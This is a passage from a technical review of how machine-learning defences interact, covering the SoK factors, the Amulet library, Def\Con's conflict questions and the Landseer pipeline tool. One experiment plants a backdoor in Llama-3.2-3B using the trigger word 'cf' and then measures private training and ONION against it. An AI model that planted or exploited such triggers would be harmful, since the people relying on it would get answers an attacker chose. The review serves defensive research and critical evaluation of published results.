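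| Distance to the decision boundary | up | down | smaller |
| Capacity | up | up | larger |

Four of the six factors predict the wrong direction. Output difference and boundary distance, the two in the group that usually dominates, predict opposite directions. The guideline gives the right answer only if the researcher picks output difference, which is almost the same as what membership inference measures. *SoK* cites the same source for this factor as for the leak itself. For this pair, the guideline therefore helps organise a known result but would not have predicted it.

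Inferring a correlation by chaining two others is also unreliable in general. If a defence has a correlation of 0.6 with some factor, and that factor has a correlation of 0.6 with a risk, the correlation between defence and risk can be anything from −0.28 to 1.

### Two predictions and their tests

Duddu and colleagues tested the guideline on two pairs that they had not found in the literature. They chose these pairs because they already had the code. Both tests used census records and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

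Duddu and colleagues predicted that group fairness would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output, because a fair model's outputs differ less between groups. They expected the effect to fade for records with more attributes, which are harder to reconstruct anyway. The results matched both predictions. With ten input attributes, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, and with 20 or 30, fairness made practically no difference. But the fair model was also six points less accurate, and any change that makes outputs less informative could hinder reconstruction, so the test does not show that the smaller difference between groups caused the increase in error.

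The other prediction was that explanations would reveal facts about the training data as a whole. The attacker had to tell from a model's explanations whether women made up 50% or 10% of its training records. The attack was right 70% to 74% of the time for the largest network, depending on the type of explanation, and close to chance for the smallest. Memorisation might account for the difference, but overfitting can't, because each network was about as accurate on test data as on training data.

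The comparison with guessing shows that explanations leak this information, but not that releasing them increases the risk, since the predictions alone may leak as much. Attack accuracy fell from 65%–81% with 15 attributes to 50%–60% with 35, which Duddu and colleagues take as confirmation that more attributes reduce the leak. However, accuracy was higher, at 70%–74%, for the largest network with all 42 attributes.

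Two correct predictions are weak support, because random guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time. The guideline also matches most of the published interactions, but Duddu and colleagues built its table of factors from much the same literature. They list 11 pairs that the guideline does not cover, mostly involving poisoning or model theft.

### What would count against the account

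The account would be weakened if a defence clearly changed a risk without changing overfitting or memorisation, or if researchers changed memorisation directly and the risk did not change with it. Duddu and colleagues say they could add further causes if researchers find any. This makes the framework as a whole hard to refute, though its individual predictions can be wrong.

Overfitting seems to be a weak predictor of membership inference risk. Li and colleagues compared the gap between training and test accuracy with attack success across models trained with different kinds of data augmentation, which alters the training images or their labels. On CIFAR10, the correlation was 0.71 for the confidence attack but only 0.22 for LiRA. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, reduced the gap but raised the share of training images that the attack identified from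 34% to 39%.

Memorisation is a better explanation. Li and colleagues measured it for 5,000 CIFAR-100 images and found that adversarial training generally increased it. But LiRA compares models trained with and without an image, and memorisation is defined by the same comparison, so the two should agree almost by construction. Risks such as discrimination or altered inputs would be a harder test of the explanation, because they are not measured with that comparison.

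### Testing interactions with Amulet

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a Python library for measuring how a defence affects both the risk it was built for and other risks. The library groups its modules by risk, and each group can contain attacks, defences and metrics.

| Risk | Attack included | Defences included |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | yes | adversarial training |
| Poisoned data | yes | outlier removal, a filter for text |
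| Model theft | yes | watermark, fingerprint |
| Membership inference | yes (LiRA) | private training |
| Reconstruction of training data | yes | private training |
| Inference of a hidden attribute | yes | none |
| Inference about the training data as a whole | yes | none |
| Discrimination | none | fairness training |

To test whether adversarial training increases the risk of membership inference, a user loads a dataset, trains one model normally and another with the adversarial training module, runs LiRA on both and compares the scores. All the attacks except poisoning, which works on datasets, take an ordinary PyTorch model, so the user does not have to write an adapter for each pair of attack and defence. However, LiRA failed on Waheed and colleagues' well-trained face model, so they validated it on a deliberately overfitted one. An unchanged score on a well-trained model might therefore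 only mean that the attack was too weak to detect a change.

Researchers tested whether private training also protects a language model from a backdoor. They adapted Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters, to judge whether sentences from SST-2, a standard text dataset, are positive or negative. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those sentences a chosen label. For comparison, the researchers tested ONION, a filter built to counter backdoors by deleting words that look out of place. The table shows how often the model gave sentences containing "cf" the attacker's label.

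| Poisoned sentences | No defence | Private training, epsilon 8 | Private training, epsilon 1 | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% | 8% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% | 8% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% | 8% |

Private training nearly eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 sentences but had almost no effect on one planted with 3,367. Testing only one of these amounts would have led to the wrong general conclusion. ONION removed the trigger every time, so the remaining 8% are probably ordinary mistakes. Private training lowered accuracy by up to two points at an epsilon of 8 and by almost eight points at an epsilon of 1.

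Waheed and colleagues relate this pattern to the way differential privacy weakens for groups of records. For *k* records, the factor e^ε in the guarantee becomes e^(kε). With 67 records and an epsilon of 1, that factor is about 10²⁹, which is too large for the guarantee to rule anything out. The protection measured at 67 sentences is therefore much stronger than the proof guarantees. The explanation that applied to watermarks is more likely, namely that the noise hides a few unusual records but the clipped gradients of thousands add up.

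Under the *SoK* account, both factors that adversarial training shares with attribute inference (guessing a hidden attribute such as race) imply a lower risk. In another experiment, on census data, the attack instead became about two points more accurate for both race and sex. The expected decrease did not appear, but this does not clearly refute the account, because Waheed and colleagues treat changes below five points as insignificant and *SoK* had warned that a different factor might dominate.

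### What Amulet and Dioptra can answer about a stack

Waheed and colleagues compared Amulet with 11 other libraries, none of which could test interactions across different kinds of risk. They did not include Dioptra, an open-source testbed from NIST, the US standards agency, which is mainly for running and recording experiments. Users supply attacks, defences and measurements as components, connect them into a workflow and run it under different settings. Dioptra records the work so that others can repeat it.

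Amulet already has the parts the face company needs to test whether adversarial training alone makes membership inference easier. It does not yet support combining two defences that act during training, such as adversarial training and private training. The company could write the combined training itself, then use Amulet's attacks to measure each risk in the finished model.

Dioptra is instead suited to testing whether a particular stack holds up across many attacks and settings, and whether another laboratory gets the same result. The company would still have to write the combined training as a component and plan runs with each defence alone, because it needs those baselines to detect a conflict. Neither tool helps much with choosing which stacks to test, and even ten defences form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

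## Predicting conflicts without running the combination

To test a combination of defences, a model owner has to train models with all of them, usually several times. Duddu and colleagues designed Def\Con to avoid this work. The owner describes each defence by a few properties, such as where it acts and what it changes, and then answers two or three yes-or-no questions about a pair. The owner uses the answers to predict whether the two defences align or conflict.

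### The different-stages rule

Def\Con replaces a simpler rule, under which two defences are compatible if and only if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). The hope is that a defence that edits the data and one that edits the model's answers will not interfere with each other.

The rule can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a combination. It accepts a backdoor watermark followed by private training because the watermark acts before training and the privacy method acts during it, but private training can stop the model from learning the watermark. It rejects a fingerprint combined with explanations because both act after training, but neither changes the model, and both kept working on the face classifier. The fingerprint's p-value stayed below 0.05, and the explanation error was 0.50, compared with 0.59 for explanations alone.

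### Four questions about a pair

Duddu and colleagues name two causes of conflict. A later defence can overwrite the changes an earlier one made, or it can remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on. Def\Con checks for both, taking the defences in the order the owner applies them.

1. Do both defences act at the same stage? If so, continue with question 2, otherwise with question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, they conflict. If it changes only some records or answers, or nothing at all, they align.
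3. Does the earlier defence rely on a risk, such as a backdoor? If not, they align.
4. Does the later defence reduce that risk, either on purpose or as a side effect? If so, they conflict. If not, they align.

Pruning changes the whole model, a patch on 10% of the training images changes only some records, and a fingerprint changes nothing. Because defences differ in how much they change, their order within a stage matters. Replacing the whole training set with synthetic images and then adding a patch to some of them passes question 2, but the reverse order fails because the replacement could remove the patches. The formal definition in the paper's appendix doesn't count the reverse order as a conflict, because it requires both defences to change everything.

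When a backdoor watermark is followed by adversarial training, the two defences act at different stages, so question 2 does not apply. The watermark relies on a risk because it is a backdoor. Duddu and colleagues answer yes to question 4, reasoning that adversarial training reduces backdoors as a side effect, so Def\Con predicts a conflict. Szyller and Asokan also measured a conflict for this pair, but the watermark survived and the model's robustness fell. An owner who answered question 4 from that measurement would say no, and Def\Con would wrongly predict that the pair is compatible.

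Another example is adversarial training followed by an API watermark, the variant of watermarking that falsifies 0.2% of the answers given to users. The stages differ again, and Duddu and colleagues hold that adversarial training does not rely on a risk, so the method predicts alignment without needing question 4. Their experiment was consistent with this. On the face classifier, watermark accuracy was 81%, against 78% for the watermark alone, and accuracy on attacked faces was 42.0%, against 37.4% for adversarial training alone. Falsifying a few answers can't make a model more robust, so the gain of almost five points probably reflects some other difference between the two experiments.

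Question 4 is the hardest to answer without an experiment, because it concerns side effects and allows only a yes or no answer. In the Amulet tests, private training stopped a backdoor planted with a few dozen sentences but not one planted with thousands of them. The patch watermark on the face classifier covers about 1,200 training images, so it might survive private training even though Def\Con predicts a conflict.

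### Eight pairs with known results

Duddu and colleagues first compared the predictions with eight results from earlier papers.

| Earlier defence | Later defence | Measured result | Different-stages rule | Def\Con |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair training data | Private training data | align | conflict | align |
| Adversarial training | Fingerprint | align | align | align |
| Private training | Fingerprint | align | align | align |
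| Private training | Explanations | align | align | align |
| Data watermark | Private training | align | align | conflict |
| Backdoor watermark | Adversarial training | conflict | align | conflict |
| Data watermark | Adversarial training | conflict | align | conflict |
| Backdoor watermark | Private training | conflict | align | conflict |

Def\Con gets seven right and the different-stages rule four. Since five of the eight pairs align, someone who always answered "align" would get five right without looking at the defences. Duddu and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of pair equal weight:

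$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{aligned pairs recognised}}{\text{all aligned pairs}}+\frac{\text{conflicts recognised}}{\text{all conflicts}}\right)$$

Def\Con correctly classified four of the five aligned pairs and all three conflicts, so its balanced accuracy is 90%, the average of 80% and 100%. The different-stages rule also classified four aligned pairs correctly but missed every conflict, so its balanced accuracy is 40%, lower than the 50% from always answering "align".

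Def\Con's one error was to predict that private training would conflict with radioactive data, whose faint marks survived the training. Duddu and colleagues had treated data watermarks as backdoors, like the patches in their own experiments.

These eight pairs are a weak test because Duddu and colleagues refined the questions on the same literature. The score also depends on how they labelled the defences. Fair and private training data act at the same stage, and Def\Con predicts this pair correctly only if the later defence changes just some of the records. Elsewhere, the paper treats both as changes to the whole dataset, so the prediction would be a conflict. With that label, and with the answer for the watermark and adversarial training changed to match the measured result, Def\Con would get five of the eight right, a balanced accuracy of 63%.

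### Thirty new pairs

The stronger test covers 30 pairs for which Duddu and colleagues found no earlier results. They ran each pair five times on the face classifier and, where possible, five times on FashionMNIST. Pairs with a fairness penalty ran only on faces, since FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing can't be compared by sex. They counted a pair as a conflict if either defence scored worse on either dataset than it did alone, ignoring differences they judged too small to matter. By this standard, 22 pairs aligned and eight conflicted.

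| Method | Aligned pairs recognised | Conflicts recognised | Pairs right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 27 | 81% |
| Def\Con, after tuning one pair | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 28 | 86% |
| Different-stages rule | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 16 | 36% |
| Always "align" | 22 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 22 | 50% |

Duddu and colleagues give only the 86% in their abstract. They reached it by changing the settings of one conflicting pair until it no longer counted as a conflict. Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), a blog post from the research group behind Def\Con, cites the 27 correct predictions, which correspond to 81%. Duddu and colleagues also credit the different-stages rule with 18 correct predictions, but their counts add up to 16.

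The different-stages rule performed worse than always answering "align" because the relationship between stage and conflict was the opposite of what the rule assumes. All six pairs that shared a stage aligned, and all eight conflicts were between defences at different stages.

### The three errors

Def\Con wrongly predicted that a fingerprint would work on a model trained with a fairness penalty. The fingerprint's p-value was 0.68, far above the 0.05 threshold for claiming ownership. Duddu and colleagues tried other penalty strengths and fingerprint settings, but none helped. They suspect that the penalty moves the model's decision boundary, which the fingerprint relies on.

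Tuning fixed one pair, a data watermark followed by an API watermark. Both worked on FashionMNIST, but on faces the API watermark's accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. One of 18 alternative settings raised it to 70%, which Duddu and colleagues accepted as similar to the baseline. That setting falsified 2% of the model's answers instead of 0.2%, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 79% to 76%. The baseline still used 0.2%. Falsifying more answers could strengthen the API watermark with or without the data watermark, so a fairer comparison would also have tested the API watermark alone at 2%.

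In the remaining error, pruning an adversarially trained model to remove backdoors also removed much of its robustness. No combination of settings fixed this. Duddu and colleagues suspect that some weights store both the backdoor and what the model learned from adversarial examples.

All three errors come from gaps in the questions. In the fingerprint and API watermark cases, the earlier defence damaged the later one, but questions 3 and 4 cover only damage to the earlier one. In the pruning case, the later defence overwrote the earlier one's effect, but Def\Con's questions cover overwriting only when both defences act at the same stage.

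Def\Con would also have predicted the pruning conflict if Duddu and colleagues had answered yes to question 3 for adversarial training, since they already answer yes to question 4 for pruning. They answer no to question 3, even though adversarial training uses adversarial examples, which they include among the risks that a defence can rely on.

### Which conflicts Def\Con can detect

Of the 11 defences in the tests, Duddu and colleagues label only three as relying on a risk: the backdoor watermark, a watermark added through the training objective, and the data watermark. None of the 30 new pairs had a second defence that acted at the same stage as the first and changed the whole model or dataset. Def\Con could therefore predict a conflict only when one of the three watermarks came before a defence that reduces backdoors, and it labelled every other pair "align". Someone who knew only not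 to remove backdoors from a model whose watermark is a backdoor would have made the same 30 predictions.

All five conflicts that Def\Con recognised are of this kind. Three of them were unavoidable because the experiment used the same trigger for the model watermark and the backdoor attack, so removing one meant removing the other. After fine-tuning, for example, attack success and watermark accuracy were both 46.92% on faces and both 10.18% on FashionMNIST. A low value means that the backdoor has been removed, but also that the watermark has been lost. Using different triggers could have shown whether a method can remove the backdoor without removing the watermark.

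The other two conflicts involve the data watermark, which has its own test and could in principle have survived. After pruning on FashionMNIST, that test still detected the watermark in four of five runs. With a smaller patch on 30% of the images, it detected the watermark in all five, but the conflict remained on faces.

The 22 aligned pairs are more varied, and some may not be aligned. Duddu and colleagues counted adversarial training and explanations as aligned, but when they applied explanations to an adversarially trained FashionMNIST model, the explanation error was 0.22, against 0.12 for explanations alone. The standard deviations were 0.01 and 0.03, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Counting the pair as a conflict would lower Def\Con's balanced accuracy before tuning from 81% to 78%.

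A verdict of alignment also doesn't account for the model's ordinary accuracy. Pruning followed by explanations counts as aligned, and on faces it reduced the backdoor's success to zero. But the resulting model classified only 64% of ordinary faces correctly, compared with 80% for the undefended model. Duddu and colleagues report that no pair predicted to align fell much below the less accurate of its two defences alone. A pair that includes pruning can meet that standard and still be inaccurate, since pruning alone reduced accuracy on faces to 65%.

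Duddu and colleagues expect the questions to work for other kinds of data because the questions don't mention images, but they have little evidence for this so far. Only four of the 11 defences could run on census records, and these gave two usable pairs. Both pairs aligned as predicted, but both consisted of a training method followed by explanations, a combination for which Def\Con always predicts alignment.

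### Pairs that share a training objective

Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training. They include adversarial training with private training, and either of these with a fairness penalty, so they matter to an owner who needs robustness, privacy and fairness. Def\Con and the different-stages rule both predict a conflict for all ten. Question 2 did not lead to a predicted conflict for any pair in either set of experiments, so these ten would have been its main test.

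In practice, two published training procedures can't both control the same training run without changes. An owner could train with one and then the other, or switch between them every few passes through the data, but Duddu and colleagues leave both options to future work.

Most of the research on such pairs instead rewrites the training objective to include both goals. A simple version for robustness and fairness is

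$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{attacked}}(\theta)+\lambda\,G(\theta)$$

where *L* is the loss on attacked images, *G* is the difference in treatment between groups, and λ sets how much the difference counts. Each update of the weights θ takes both terms into account, so neither defence overwrites the other afterwards. If λ is close to zero, the model is trained almost entirely for robustness. Raising λ makes it fairer, usually at some cost to robustness or ordinary accuracy.

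Duddu and colleagues survey several more specialised versions. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records and fairness methods pull it closer, so some researchers give small groups more weight in the loss on attacked images. Private training tends to work less well for small groups. One explanation is that clipping changes the direction of the gradients, so several methods vary the clipping limit. Outlier filters, which act on the data, may remove too many records from minority groups, so some methods adjust each record's outlier score according to its group.

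These methods show that published defences can conflict even when their goals are compatible. However, the survey cites proofs that a binary classifier can't be private, fair and highly accurate at the same time, so a shared objective for privacy and fairness can improve the trade-off but not remove it.

A shared objective also takes more work than chaining finished defences, because someone has to design it for each pair, change the training code and tune the balance between the two. Some versions work only for simple models. One that adds noise to the objective itself requires a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global one, which suits logistic regression but not neural networks. Fingerprints and explanations aren't used in training, so they have no term to add to the objective. Duddu and colleagues found no earlier work that combined more than two defences in this way.

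Def\Con is a reasonable first check for the face company before it adds an API watermark or explanations to a finished model, because it takes almost no effort. If the company also needs to combine adversarial training with differential privacy, it would have to look for a joint method, because Def\Con only predicts that the standard versions will conflict.

### From pairs to larger stacks

When there are three or more defences, Def\Con checks them in pairs. It starts with any stage that contains several defences and looks for an order in which no neighbouring pair conflicts. Under question 2, this means that at most one defence per stage may change the whole model or dataset, and it must come first. Def\Con then treats the defences at that stage as a single unit and checks whether any of them relies on a risk that a defence at a later stage reduces. It rejects the whole combination if any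 pair conflicts.

This saves a great deal of work if the pairwise verdicts are correct, because ten defences can form 1,013 stacks of two or more but only 45 pairs.

Duddu and colleagues tested six combinations of three defences, all built from pairs that had aligned in their earlier experiments. The table shows the results on faces, with each defence's standalone score in brackets.

| Stack, in order | Accuracy on ordinary faces | Scores in the stack (alone) |
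|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, explanations, API watermark | 74.3% | accuracy on attacked faces 39.2% (37.4%); explanation error 0.17 (0.59); watermark accuracy 73.3% (78.1%) |
| Fine-tuning, explanations, API watermark | 79.4% | attack success 66.7% (56.6%); explanation error 0.52 (0.59); watermark accuracy 77.1% (78.1%) |
| Pruning, explanations, API watermark | 67.0% | attack success 1.9% (8.6%); explanation error 0.17 (0.59); watermark accuracy 81.9% (78.1%) |
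| Data watermark, fairness penalty, explanations | 77.5% | watermark detection 100% (100%); equalised-odds gap 0.0 points (10.9); explanation error 0.01 (0.59) |
| Data watermark, fairness penalty, API watermark | 79.2% | watermark detection 100% (100%); equalised-odds gap 0.0 points (10.9); watermark accuracy 73.3% (78.1%) |
| Fairness penalty, pruning, explanations | 69.4% | equalised-odds gap 8.1 points (10.9); attack success 0.1% (8.6%); explanation error 0.05 (0.59) |

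Most scores are at least as good as those of the single defences, and where they are worse, the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Aalto SSG describe these as the first effective combinations of three defences in the literature.

Some of the numbers need checking, though. The equalised-odds gap is exactly zero in all five runs of both stacks that combine a data watermark with the fairness penalty. A model that misclassifies a fifth of all faces is unlikely to have identical error rates for men and women in every run. The gap would be zero if the researchers had measured it on faces with the watermark patch, which should all get the same prediction, but they do not report doing so.

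The three stacks without a fairness penalty were also tested on FashionMNIST, but only the one with fine-tuning clearly supports the predictions. Its results are plausible and match those of the single defences. The stack with adversarial training, explanations and an API watermark had an explanation error of 0.96, eight times that of explanations alone, which would count as a conflict under Duddu and colleagues' standard for pairs. The pruning stack's results are identical to the fine-tuning stack's down to the last decimal, which suggests a copying error. Pruning alone left the backdoor working 66% of the time on this dataset, but the reported figure for the stack is 9.8%.

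The extension assumes that every conflict in a stack already appears in one of its pairs. Small losses can break this assumption. Suppose a watermark with 100 matches loses 15 to each of three other defences, and the owner tolerates a loss of up to 20. Every pair passes, but if the losses add up, the full stack keeps only 55 matches. Sharma and colleagues object that Def\Con is less useful for larger stacks because it is built mainly for pairs. Duddu and colleagues call the pairwise approach "principled and not limiting", but concede in their appendix that larger combinations can introduce new conflicts. Their experiments could not show how often this happens, because they tested only six stacks and Def\Con predicted alignment for all of them.

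## How Landseer builds and compares defence pipelines

Some conflicts may appear only in larger stacks of defences, and the only sure way to find them is to run those stacks. Landseer, which Sharma and colleagues at Purdue University described in a May 2026 preprint, automates this. The user chooses a dataset, a model architecture and candidate defences for each pipeline stage. Landseer then runs and scores every valid stack of those defences.

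A researcher with a new defence could package it once and test it alongside existing ones. The face company could test the stack it plans to deploy, find out which defences interfere with each other, and look for a more compatible replacement. The preprint links to an anonymous copy of the code for reviewers. Sharma and colleagues aim to release the code under an open-source licence if a venue accepts the paper.

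Landseer distinguishes two kinds of composability. Structural composability means a defence's inputs and outputs let it run in a chain with other tools. Qualitative composability means the chained defences also keep their effectiveness and the model's accuracy. A backdoor watermark and private training are structurally composable, because the watermark produces a dataset and private training takes one as input. They were not qualitatively composable on CIFAR10, because the watermark disappeared.

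### From 35 papers to 11 defences

To find defences for Landseer, Sharma and colleagues searched 12 years of research and the main open-source machine learning libraries. They picked 35 papers covering robustness to altered inputs, outlier and backdoor removal, privacy, watermarks, fingerprints, fairness and explanations. Fewer than half of these papers remained by the time they ran the first combination of defences.

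| Step | Papers left | Reason for the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Initial selection | 35 | |
| Public code exists | 24 | 11 papers had none |
| Code works on images | 20 | 4 were for tables of data |
| Code runs and gives consistent results | 14 | 6 could not be made to work |

These counts don't quite match the survey table in the same preprint, which lists 37 papers, 12 of them without public code. The text also attributes the last six exclusions to irreparable bugs, but the table reports such bugs for only two defences. One of the two is radioactive data, so Landseer can't check Szyller and Asokan's finding that adversarial training erases its mark.

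The preprint gives settings for 11 defences from ten papers. Two of the defences come from the private training paper by Abadi and colleagues.

| Stage | Defences with reported settings |
|---|---|
| Before training | a backdoor watermark (a 5-by-5-pixel patch on 10% of the images); an outlier filter |
| During training | adversarial training; private training; a watermark in the model's weights; a method that skips records with suspicious labels |
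| After training | a network that cleans perturbations out of inputs; pruning of backdoored parts |
| Deployment | a fingerprint (dataset inference); a privacy method; explanations |

The input-cleaning network doesn't fit well in its row. It leaves the classifier unchanged and works on users' inputs, so by Landseer's own definitions it is a deployment defence.

Only one of the four fingerprints, dataset inference, had public code, so Landseer's findings about fingerprints apply only to that method. Four of the five fairness methods work on tables of data, and the settings don't include the fifth, so the face company could learn little from these experiments about adding a fairness penalty.

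### Why defences fail to fit

Sharma and colleagues set six requirements for including a defence in a pipeline. Most failures in their survey happened at the first three.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The code is public | A defence against altered inputs had no public code |
| Reproducible | The original code and data give the published result, within 3% | One adversarial training method needed an obsolete version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips |
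| Replicable | Results stay consistent with other data or modified code | An outlier detector worked on its original datasets but not on CIFAR10 |
| Self-contained | The defence runs in an isolated environment | The watermark code by Adi, Baum and colleagues relies on old versions of PyTorch and CUDA |
| Extensible | The defence works with other image datasets and architectures | Private training failed on one common network and worked on another |
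| Modular | The inputs and outputs fit a pipeline stage | An outlier detector returned labels instead of a dataset |

A defence can fail one requirement and still be usable. The adversarial training method with the obsolete CUDA version did not reproduce its original results, but it gave consistent results after an update, and Landseer uses it. Unlike the method of Mądry and colleagues, it adds a penalty when an attack changes the model's outputs on an image. Sharma and colleagues left out Mądry's code because its framework was incompatible with the other tools.

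The outlier detector had a small structural problem. It returned a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each suspicious image. A person could use the list to delete those images by hand, but a training program needs a dataset as input. Sharma and colleagues added a step that removes the flagged images and passes on the rest.

A defence tied to one training recipe is harder to fix. One method in the survey prepares a network for robustness by training it to recognise altered versions of the same picture. It runs before the main training, but it produces a partly trained network that needs a specific kind of fine-tuning. The owner therefore can't follow it with a different training defence, even though the two nominally belong to different stages.

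An adaptation can also change what a defence guarantees. Batch normalisation, a common network component, rescales an image's internal values using averages over all the images in the same batch. Private training needs a separate gradient for each record, and these averages mix the records together. Sharma and colleagues write in their description of the experiments that they kept batch normalisation but stopped it from storing averages across batches, whereas in a note to their survey table they write that they used a network without it. If they kept it, one photograph could still affect how the network processed the rest of its batch. Clipping that photograph's own gradient would then not fully limit its influence, and the calculated epsilon would be wrong. This hardly matters at Landseer's target epsilon of 50, which already offers no meaningful protection, but it would matter to an owner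 who reused the same code with an epsilon of 3.

### How much published code works

Sharma and colleagues got 14 of 35 papers (40%) to work, and compare this with about 20% in a much larger survey, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023). For that survey, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues collected 744 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, including every paper they found that trained a machine learning model and reported its performance. No code was available for 60% of the papers, and 56% of the available code did not run at all. So about 18% of the papers had code that ran, and running is an easier test than reproducing the published result.

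The two percentages measure different things. Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions that came with the code and spent at most an hour on repairs. The Purdue group updated libraries, moved one defence from Python 2 to Python 3 and rewrote another for PyTorch. The group also chose papers to represent the field, while Olszewski and colleagues included every paper that met their criteria. Choosing well-known defences and spending more time on repairs would be expected to give the Purdue group a higher success rate even if the field had not improved.

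Security conferences have tried to raise the rate with committees that test the code behind accepted papers. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in code availability after the first of the four conferences introduced such a committee in 2020. Code that had passed the test worked more often than other code, but submission was voluntary, so researchers with well-prepared code may have been more willing to submit it.

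Even tested research code can be hard to reuse. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, a University of Southern California team examined 97 pieces of security research code from 2020 and one recent year, all of which had already earned a badge for reproducing their papers' results. According to Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, about 12% were missing or incomplete, and another 23 needed unusual hardware or software. The team got 43 of the remaining 62 running within an hour, and 23 of those took less than ten minutes of active work. Three had stopped working only four months after their evaluation.

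A tool like Landseer therefore needs ongoing maintenance as well as initial repairs. It also needs each defence to produce output that the next tool can use, which the badges don't test. For example, code that reproduces every number in its paper can still return a list of labels when the next tool needs a dataset.

### Containers with fixed folders

The defences in Landseer need different versions of Python, PyTorch and CUDA, so no single installation can run them all. Landseer therefore puts each defence in a container, a package that contains a program and the exact libraries it needs. Every container has the same three folders: one for the results of earlier steps, one for the dataset and architecture settings, and one where the defence writes its own result.

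Suppose the face company wants to filter its photographs and then train adversarially. Landseer starts the filter's container with the photographs in the data folder. The filter writes a smaller dataset to its output folder. Landseer then starts the adversarial training container with that dataset as input, and this container writes out a trained model. Neither program needs code specific to the other. If their file formats differ, Landseer inserts a conversion step.

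Such a step could damage a defence, so Sharma and colleagues test each one twice. They run it outside Landseer, then as the only defence in a Landseer pipeline, and compare the results with stored target values. This catches a conversion that harms a defence running alone, but it can miss problems that arise only when defences are combined. For instance, a watermarking program might record the marked images by their position in the dataset. If an outlier filter then removed 500 images, the positions would shift, and a later test could check the wrong images and make a working watermark seem to have failed.

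### Counting the possible pipelines

The number of stacks grows very quickly with the number of tools. If there are three tools at each of the four stages (12 in all) and the owner can include or leave out each one, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible stacks, counting the model with no defence.

Order can matter too. The order of the stages is fixed, but tools within a stage can swap places. With *n* tools at a stage, the number of ordered selections is

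$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{n!}{(n-k)!}$$

where *k* is the number of tools chosen. For three tools this gives 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16: one way to choose none, three ways to choose one, six ways to choose two in order, and six ways to arrange all three. Four such stages give 16⁴ = 65,536 stacks. Adding a fourth tool to each stage raises the total to nearly 18 million.

Structural limits rule out many of these combinations. A second training defence can't start from the first one's trained model, because training defences take a dataset and an architecture as input. If each model can have only one training defence, that stage has four options (none, or one of three) instead of 16, and the total falls from 65,536 to 16,384. Allowing at most one tool at every stage leaves 4⁴ = 256.

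Without any limit, the 11 defences with reported settings would form 26,000 ordered stacks. Allowing only one training defence per model reduces this to 2,000, and also allowing only one deployment defence reduces it to 500. Sharma and colleagues report more than 700 combinations for their full set of tools.

The limit on training defences makes the search feasible, but it excludes pairs such as adversarial training with private training. Duddu and colleagues' experiments also excluded such pairs. Landseer could include a joint method for such a pair as a single new tool.

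### Running shared steps once

Many stacks begin with the same steps, so Landseer stores the result of each step for reuse. If ten stacks filter the data and train adversarially before they diverge, Landseer needs to filter and train only once. It gives each step an identifier calculated from the tool, its settings and its input files, and runs the step only if there is no stored result with that identifier. Changing the filter's settings changes its identifier, so Landseer runs the filter again. If the filter's output also changes, the later steps get new identifiers and Landseer reruns them too.

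In the example with at most one of three tools per stage, the 256 stacks need only 16 training runs, because there are four versions of the dataset (unfiltered, or processed by one of three tools) and four ways to train on each. Running every stack from the beginning would take 256 training runs. At two hours per run, training time falls from 512 hours to 32. Later steps still have to run more often, but deployment defences such as fingerprints don't change the model and usually take less time than training it.

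Stacks that reuse the same trained model don't provide independent evidence. In this example, each trained model appears in 16 stacks, so if it happens to be unusually accurate, all 16 look good. Landseer can repeat stacks with different random seeds to reduce this problem.

Sharing a trained model makes some comparisons more reliable. An owner can measure the effect of pruning by comparing the same model before and after it is pruned, so chance differences in training cancel out. Measuring the effect of a data filter requires comparing two separately trained models, and the difference between them includes chance variation from both training runs. A three-point change is therefore stronger evidence about pruning than about the filter.

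### Tracing a change to the smallest stack

Among hundreds of results, one bad pair of tools may lower accuracy in dozens of stacks. Landseer looks for the smallest stack in which the loss appears. It repeats the search for each tool and compares every stack that contains the tool with the same stack without it.

The preprint illustrates this with four tools. Tool A works on the data, B trains the model, and C1 and C2 modify the trained model. The table adds invented accuracy figures for the search on tool A, with C2 applied before C1.

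| Other tools in the stack | Accuracy without A | Accuracy with A | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| B | 85% | 84% | −1 |
| C1 | 89% | 89% | 0 |
| C2 | 88% | 78% | −10 |
| B, C1 | 84% | 83% | −1 |
| B, C2 | 83% | 73% | −10 |
| C2, C1 | 87% | 77% | −10 |
| B, C2, C1 | 82% | 71% | −11 |

The search starts from the largest stack, where adding A causes a loss of 11 points. It then removes one of the other tools at a time. Removing C2 nearly eliminates the loss, so that branch ends. Removing either B or C1 leaves a loss of 10 points, and both branches lead to the stack of A and C2. The only smaller stack that still contains A is A alone, which causes no loss, so the search identifies the pair A and C2 as the source of the change.

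The same method works for the defences' own scores. If C2 removes backdoors, comparing the attack success rate with and without A shows whether A makes C2 less effective. A's watermark accuracy can't be compared this way, because the stack without A has no watermark. But when Landseer repeats the search for C2, it compares the pair with A alone, which shows whether C2 harms the watermark. For a pair, the two searches together give each defence's score both alone and in the stack.

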